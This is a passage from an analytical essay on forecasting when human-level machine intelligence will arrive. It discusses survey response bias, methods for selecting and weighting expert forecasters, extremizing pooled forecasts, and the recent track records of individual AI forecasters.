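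A stronger defence is that errors about early milestones may say little about HLMI. Since HLMI requires machines to do every task, it arrives only when they can do the last one:

date of HLMI = the latest of the dates for all tasks.

Suppose a panel expects AI to master mathematics in 2054, household repairs in 2045, and everything else sooner. It should then expect HLMI in 2054. If AI masters mathematics in 2026 but household repairs only in 2060, HLMI arrives six years later than forecast, even though mathematics came 28 years early. The 2016 panel erred in both directions. Its forecast for mathematics was too late, but it expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, and Alexander still counted that as unreached in 2023.

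This argument holds only if progress on one task doesn't speed up the rest. AI research may be an exception, because machines that do AI research could help to build machines that repair houses. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly in this way but disagreed about when. The scored milestones are good evidence that these panels underestimated progress in language and mathematics, but much weaker evidence that 2042 is too late for HLMI.

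### Who answers

When 80% or 90% of the people invited don't answer, those who do may be unusual. After the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In the published abstract of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported that most groups responded at similar rates. These checks cover only traits the organisers could observe. Someone's view of AI might affect whether they answer, although the organisers left the survey's subject out of the 2016 invitation to reduce this risk.

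Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 shows how uneven response rates can affect a median. They invited four groups, and 65% of the group from two AGI conferences answered, compared with 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The AGI conference group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the respondents. Its median year was 2040, the same as the whole survey's, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

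The AI Impacts results also depend on the mix of respondents. In 2016, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than people who had studied in North America. In 2023, the Asian-educated respondents expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else. A survey with a different share of each group would have given a different date. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict people's HLMI dates in 2016.

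The surveys probably reach too few people at the companies that build the most advanced models. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Portfolio reports that these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so the organisers think the December 2024 round under-represents the companies' staff. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, so the missing people would probably give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues mention a possible bias towards earlier dates, since people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

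Even so, adding the missing people might not change the date much, because a pooled forecast mostly reflects its largest group, even if a small group knows more. Suppose the missing people make up 10% of the researchers whose views matter, and all of them are certain that HLMI will come before the survey's 50% year. Adding them would raise the pooled probability for that year from 50% to 55%. The new 50% year would be the year when the old curve reached about 44%, since 0.9 × 44.4% + 10% = 50%. On a curve like the one from 2023, which climbed from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, that is only a few years earlier.

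The companies' leaders may be such a group. Todd found that their recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, since things they expected in six months took six to 18 months, while most other groups expected slower progress than occurred. 80,000 Hours adds that the leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but also have money to raise and products to promote.

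## Can a better forecaster or a smaller panel be picked in advance?

Every tournament has a participant who beat the crowd's median, and this would be so even if everybody were equally skilled. Beating the median in one tournament therefore doesn't by itself show that a person is better at forecasting when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

Suppose 300 people forecast when a machine will first work. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on the true date, with a standard deviation of 20 years. About 4% of the forecasts, or 12 of the 300, fall within a year of the true date, and the closest is typically about a month off. Now suppose a shared error moves every forecast 15 years later. The group's average is then 15 years off, but the closest forecast is still only about six weeks off, and about 130 of the 300 people beat the average. They do so by luck,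 so their success doesn't help predict who will do well on the next question.

A longer record helps, but it has to be very long. If the same 300 people answer ten unrelated questions, luck alone will typically give the best record among them an error of about 8.5 years instead of 20. If one of them really is twice as good as the rest, with a typical error of 10 years, that person has only about a 30% chance of having the best record after ten questions, but about an 80% chance of being in the top ten. An organiser who can't identify the best forecaster may therefore still be able to find a group that includes them.

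### Small panels of economists

In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. In the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, use his case to introduce a compromise between following the best forecaster and averaging everyone. They rank people by past accuracy and average the forecasts of the top few.

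They tested this on about 31,700 numerical estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The table shows how much smaller each strategy's error was than the average member's. The figures for small crowds are averages over crowd sizes from two to ten people.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
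| Best member in the last round | 12% | 15% |
| Best member over all earlier rounds | 25% | 10% |
| Small crowd, chosen on the last round | 34% | 26% |
| Small crowd, chosen on all earlier rounds | 42% | 24% |

Small crowds clearly beat the best member in both kinds of data. Their advantage over the average of everyone was smaller, and it was statistically clear only for economists chosen by their performance in the last round.

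People who choose which forecasters to rely on tend to choose too few. In another experiment, Mannes and colleagues paid 80 students for accuracy over 24 rounds of choosing which of 11 economists' interest-rate forecasts to rely on. Three of the economists beat the panel's average over the whole period, but only 16 of the 80 students did. Students who had to pick either one economist or the average of all 11 picked one economist 80% of the time. Students who could pick any subset most often picked two. Following the previous round's top two would have been less accurate than averaging all 11, though following its top three would have been slightly more accurate.

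The published version of this research supports somewhat larger panels. According to the Fuqua School of Business, the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the full crowd, and adding more people made the average forecast less accurate.

It's unclear how much of a forecaster's record to use. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, studied forecasters in the United States and the euro area. Panels chosen on their members' records over the last quarter or year had about 16% less squared error than the full crowd, but panels chosen on all past quarters did no better than the crowd. A long record is less affected by luck, but it may reflect skills that no longer help once the economy changes.

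Olsson and Loveday's best method starts with everyone and repeatedly drops the person whose removal most improves the group's past accuracy. It reduced squared error by 26%. But they compared ten methods, and picking the best one afterwards is also selecting in hindsight, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, rank people by how much they improve the crowd's forecast. A person's *contribution* is the crowd's score with that person minus its score without them, averaged over past questions. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 30% and 70%, averaging 40%. Including the third person lowers the crowd's squared error from 0.56 to 0.36 if the event happens, and raises it from 0.06 to 0.16 if it doesn't. The method drops everyone whose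 contribution is negative and weights the others by their contributions.

Budescu and Chen tried this on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten questions. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 75 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the plain average scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted average scored 88.3. Weighting people by their own past scores instead lowered the result to 77.4. Volunteers tended to do well or badly on the same questions, so their own scores did little to distinguish them. Contribution weighting instead gives the most credit to people who are right when the crowd is wrong.

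The method also beat the plain average on 71 of 90 later events, using weights based only on events that had already resolved, but it did worse on economic events. When Budescu and Chen applied it to the European Central Bank's panel of professional forecasters, it improved inflation forecasts but did not clearly improve growth forecasts. On growth, neither the weighted nor the plain average beat a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability.

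About a fifth of the inflation forecasters helped the crowd in some periods and harmed it in others. One started badly and improved, while another started well and got worse. Anyone who judged the second forecaster by the early years would have been misled.

### Calibration questions

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, described in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), tests experts during the study itself. Besides the study's main questions, experts answer *calibration questions* from their own field, giving a range for each answer. They don't know the true values, but the analyst will. The analyst then scores them on whether the true values fall inside their ranges as often as they should, and on how narrow the ranges are. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight, and experts whose ranges are too unreliable get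 a weight of zero.

A fair test sets the weights on some questions and judges them on others. With ten calibration questions, the analyst can set the weights from eight and score the weighted pool on the other two, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and average the scores. By this test, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the count to 42 of 49 in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Equal weights gave slightly more reliable ranges, but performance weights gave much narrower ones and so had the better combined score.

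Earlier tests of the method had mixed results. In one, performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke thinks those tests, which left out one question at a time, were biased against performance weights. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which should make no difference if nobody is consistently better. The differences between experts were much larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts were consistently better within a study.

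For someone who wants only a best guess, most of the improvement over averaging the experts' medians came from pooling their whole distributions, which doesn't require identifying the better experts. Averaging the medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as pooling the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights.

Colson and Cooke admit that researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions of interest, since analysts consult experts when the answer is unavailable. The method therefore depends on experts who do well on the calibration questions also doing well on the questions of interest. That is plausible when both are about food poisoning, but less so when the calibration question is about a benchmark score next year and the question of interest is when HLMI will arrive.

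### Making the pool more confident

Another way to improve a crowd is to keep all its members and *extremize* their pooled probability, which means pushing it further from 50%. A common method converts the probability to odds and raises them to some power. With a power of 2, a pooled probability of 70% goes from odds of 7/3 to 49/9, or about 84%.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why it can help to extremize an average forecast, which means moving it further from 50%. First, when the right probability is 95%, a forecast can be at most five points too high but much further too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Second, people know different things. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Together the evidence justifies odds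 of (7/3)³, or about 93%, but their average is still 70%. If all three had read the same report, 70% would be right. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, therefore recommends extremizing only when forecasters bring different evidence.

The Good Judgment Project won IARPA's geopolitical forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Its researchers extremized their volunteers' pooled forecasts, and Satopää et al. (2014) derived a rule for doing so from the average log odds. Mellers and colleagues found that extremizing improved averaged forecasts of international events. Conditions were good because many people with different sources were answering questions that would resolve within months. The researchers could also use resolved questions to choose how far to extremize. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that this choice gives the analyst an extra number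 to adjust.

Extremizing can make a pooled forecast worse when the forecasters share a large error. If a pool gives a machine a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and it arrives in 2033, extremizing with a power of 2 would have cut the 30% to 16% and raised the squared error from 0.49 to 0.71. Extremizing a whole curve doesn't move the median year, because 50% stays at 50%. With the same power, the pooled HLMI curve from AI Impacts' 2023 survey would still reach 50% in 2047, but its 10% for 2027 would become 1% and its 80% for 2110 would become 94%. If 2047 is wrong because of an error most researchers share, the extremized curve would have the same wrong median, with much less uncertainty around it.

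It isn't even clear whether extremizing should raise or lower a pooled probability. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that it should move the probability away from the base rate, the frequency of similar events, not 50%. If the base rate is 10%, a pooled 39% should go up, whereas the usual method would lower it. Nobody knows the base rate for the arrival of HLMI.

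### Scoring the written reasons

Most people who forecast HLMI have no track record, but many can explain their forecasts. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. They combined the scores into one measure of quality. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.19 for single forecasts, where luck matters a lot, but 0.51 for forecasters over a season.

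The measure worked better for finding weak forecasters than for finding the best ones. Extreme confidence and one-sided use of evidence were among the clearest signs of a poor forecast. Human readers were worse judges than the model in this tournament. They tended to prefer longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues then used the measure to choose panels. They compared pooling the first 30 forecasts on each question with pooling only the best 20 or ten of them. Choosing people by their average quality of reasoning over the season improved the crowd's accuracy, as did choosing them by their accuracy in the previous season. Choosing individual forecasts by the quality of their explanations helped little, especially when they pooled with a median, which already limits the influence of a few poor forecasts.

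Past accuracy was still the best predictor of a forecaster's later accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for reasoning quality in the same comparison. AI survey organisers could use written reasons to screen out careless answers. But the model learned to recognise good reasoning from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and a well-argued forecast for 2045 can still rest on an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

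### From short-range accuracy to AI dates

The obvious way to choose a panel to forecast HLMI would be to score people on AI questions that resolve soon and keep the best. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

The more accurate participants didn't consistently give higher or lower long-range estimates than the others, so their short-range record doesn't favour either side of the long-range dispute. Short-range skill may still help with long-range forecasts, since nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right. The 38 questions also covered several subjects, and the long-range questions were about catastrophes, so accuracy on AI questions could still be linked to the dates people give for HLMI. But there are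 too few resolved AI questions per person to identify the best forecasters reliably.

### People who did well recently

Some individuals nevertheless predicted recent AI progress more accurately than the crowds did. In his October 2026 scoring, Todd ranks *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress, among the most accurate forecasts. He also scores his own forecasts, and the table gives some results for both.

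| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best LiveCodeBench Pro score by end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Todd: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by end of 2027 | 7% chance | Apparently solved in September 2026 |
| Todd: annualised revenue of leading AI companies at end of 2026 | $225 billion | May prove too high |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
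| *AI 2027*: overall pace of events | That of the scenario | 70–90% as fast |

Todd's forecasts were better than most because they were higher, but several were still much too low. Of the five formal forecasts he counts, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow. *AI 2027* was too fast overall, though it underestimated revenue. Its authors meant it as the most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median, so they should have expected a somewhat slower outcome.

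Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have also moved a good deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Over three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. At the time, they were using an estimate that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

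The change came partly from new measurements of how long a task AI can do, and partly from Kokotajlo's judgement of what would be enough. He had thought AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered this to one year because a new model impressed him. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, as he estimates, the lower requirement alone brings his date forward by about six months. No benchmark result so far can show whether three years or one is the right requirement.

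By Todd's scoring, company leaders have a good record compared with the surveys, but some things took up to three times as long as they expected. At that ratio, something they expect in five years could take 15. The ratio may not hold over longer periods, because a leader talking about the next six months has often seen the system in question and can influence its release date.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated AI research sooner than they do. They argue that if nobody at those companies thought AI could replace their software engineers by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't. That some researchers there do think so is therefore evidence that it could, though weak evidence, because many other researchers expect it later.

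### Skill or a lean toward speed

These forecasters may understand AI better than the crowd, or they may expect fast progress on everything and happen to have been scored while progress was fast. If they have that bias, their next forecasts can be much worse than those of people who scored well by luck, whose next forecasts will be average. Suppose ten milestones all come four years sooner than the median forecast. The best scores will go to people who habitually give dates four years earlier than the median. If the next ten milestones come four years later than the median, the same people will be off by eight years and the median by only four.

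Scoring forecasters on more questions doesn't help identify the better ones if the answers all depend on the same surprise. People who assumed that the faster progress of 2024 would continue did well on most benchmarks. Contribution weights would reward them too, since they were right when the crowd was wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' faster forecasts were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture, as one would expect if they leaned towards predicting fast progress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, but there were so many public predictions that someone was likely to get it right.

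The case for skill is that the better forecasters gave reasons that later events supported. In March 2025 Todd argued that four methods of improving AI would keep working through 2028, and so far they have: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and building agents around them. He did not expect fast change everywhere, and like most forecasters he correctly predicted that the economy would change little by now. His forecasts improved after he realised that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%, and corrected for this. Kokotajlo and colleagues publish their reasons and revise their dates in both directions, which people with a fixed bias towards early or late dates would have less reason to do.

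But both of Todd's corrections moved his forecasts toward faster progress, so a stronger lean in that direction would have produced the same improvement. The lean explains the scores at least as well as skill does, and it needs fewer assumptions. A forecaster with that lean may still be worth following. If AI researchers keep underestimating progress for the next ten years, someone who always expects more than they do will keep beating them, whatever the reason. Wind-power experts also underestimated progress, but the RAND panels overestimated it for fusion.

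Forecasts of which abilities will come late would distinguish skill from a general tendency to expect fast progress better than another benchmark on which AI improves quickly. Someone with that tendency will predict early dates for household robots as well as for mathematical proofs, while a skilled forecaster should be able to say whether one will come decades before the other. The 2016 survey panel failed this test when it expected AI to fold laundry long before it could publish in a top mathematics journal. Organisers could now ask the people with the best recent records about such pairs of abilities, and score their answers as each milestone is reached or missed.
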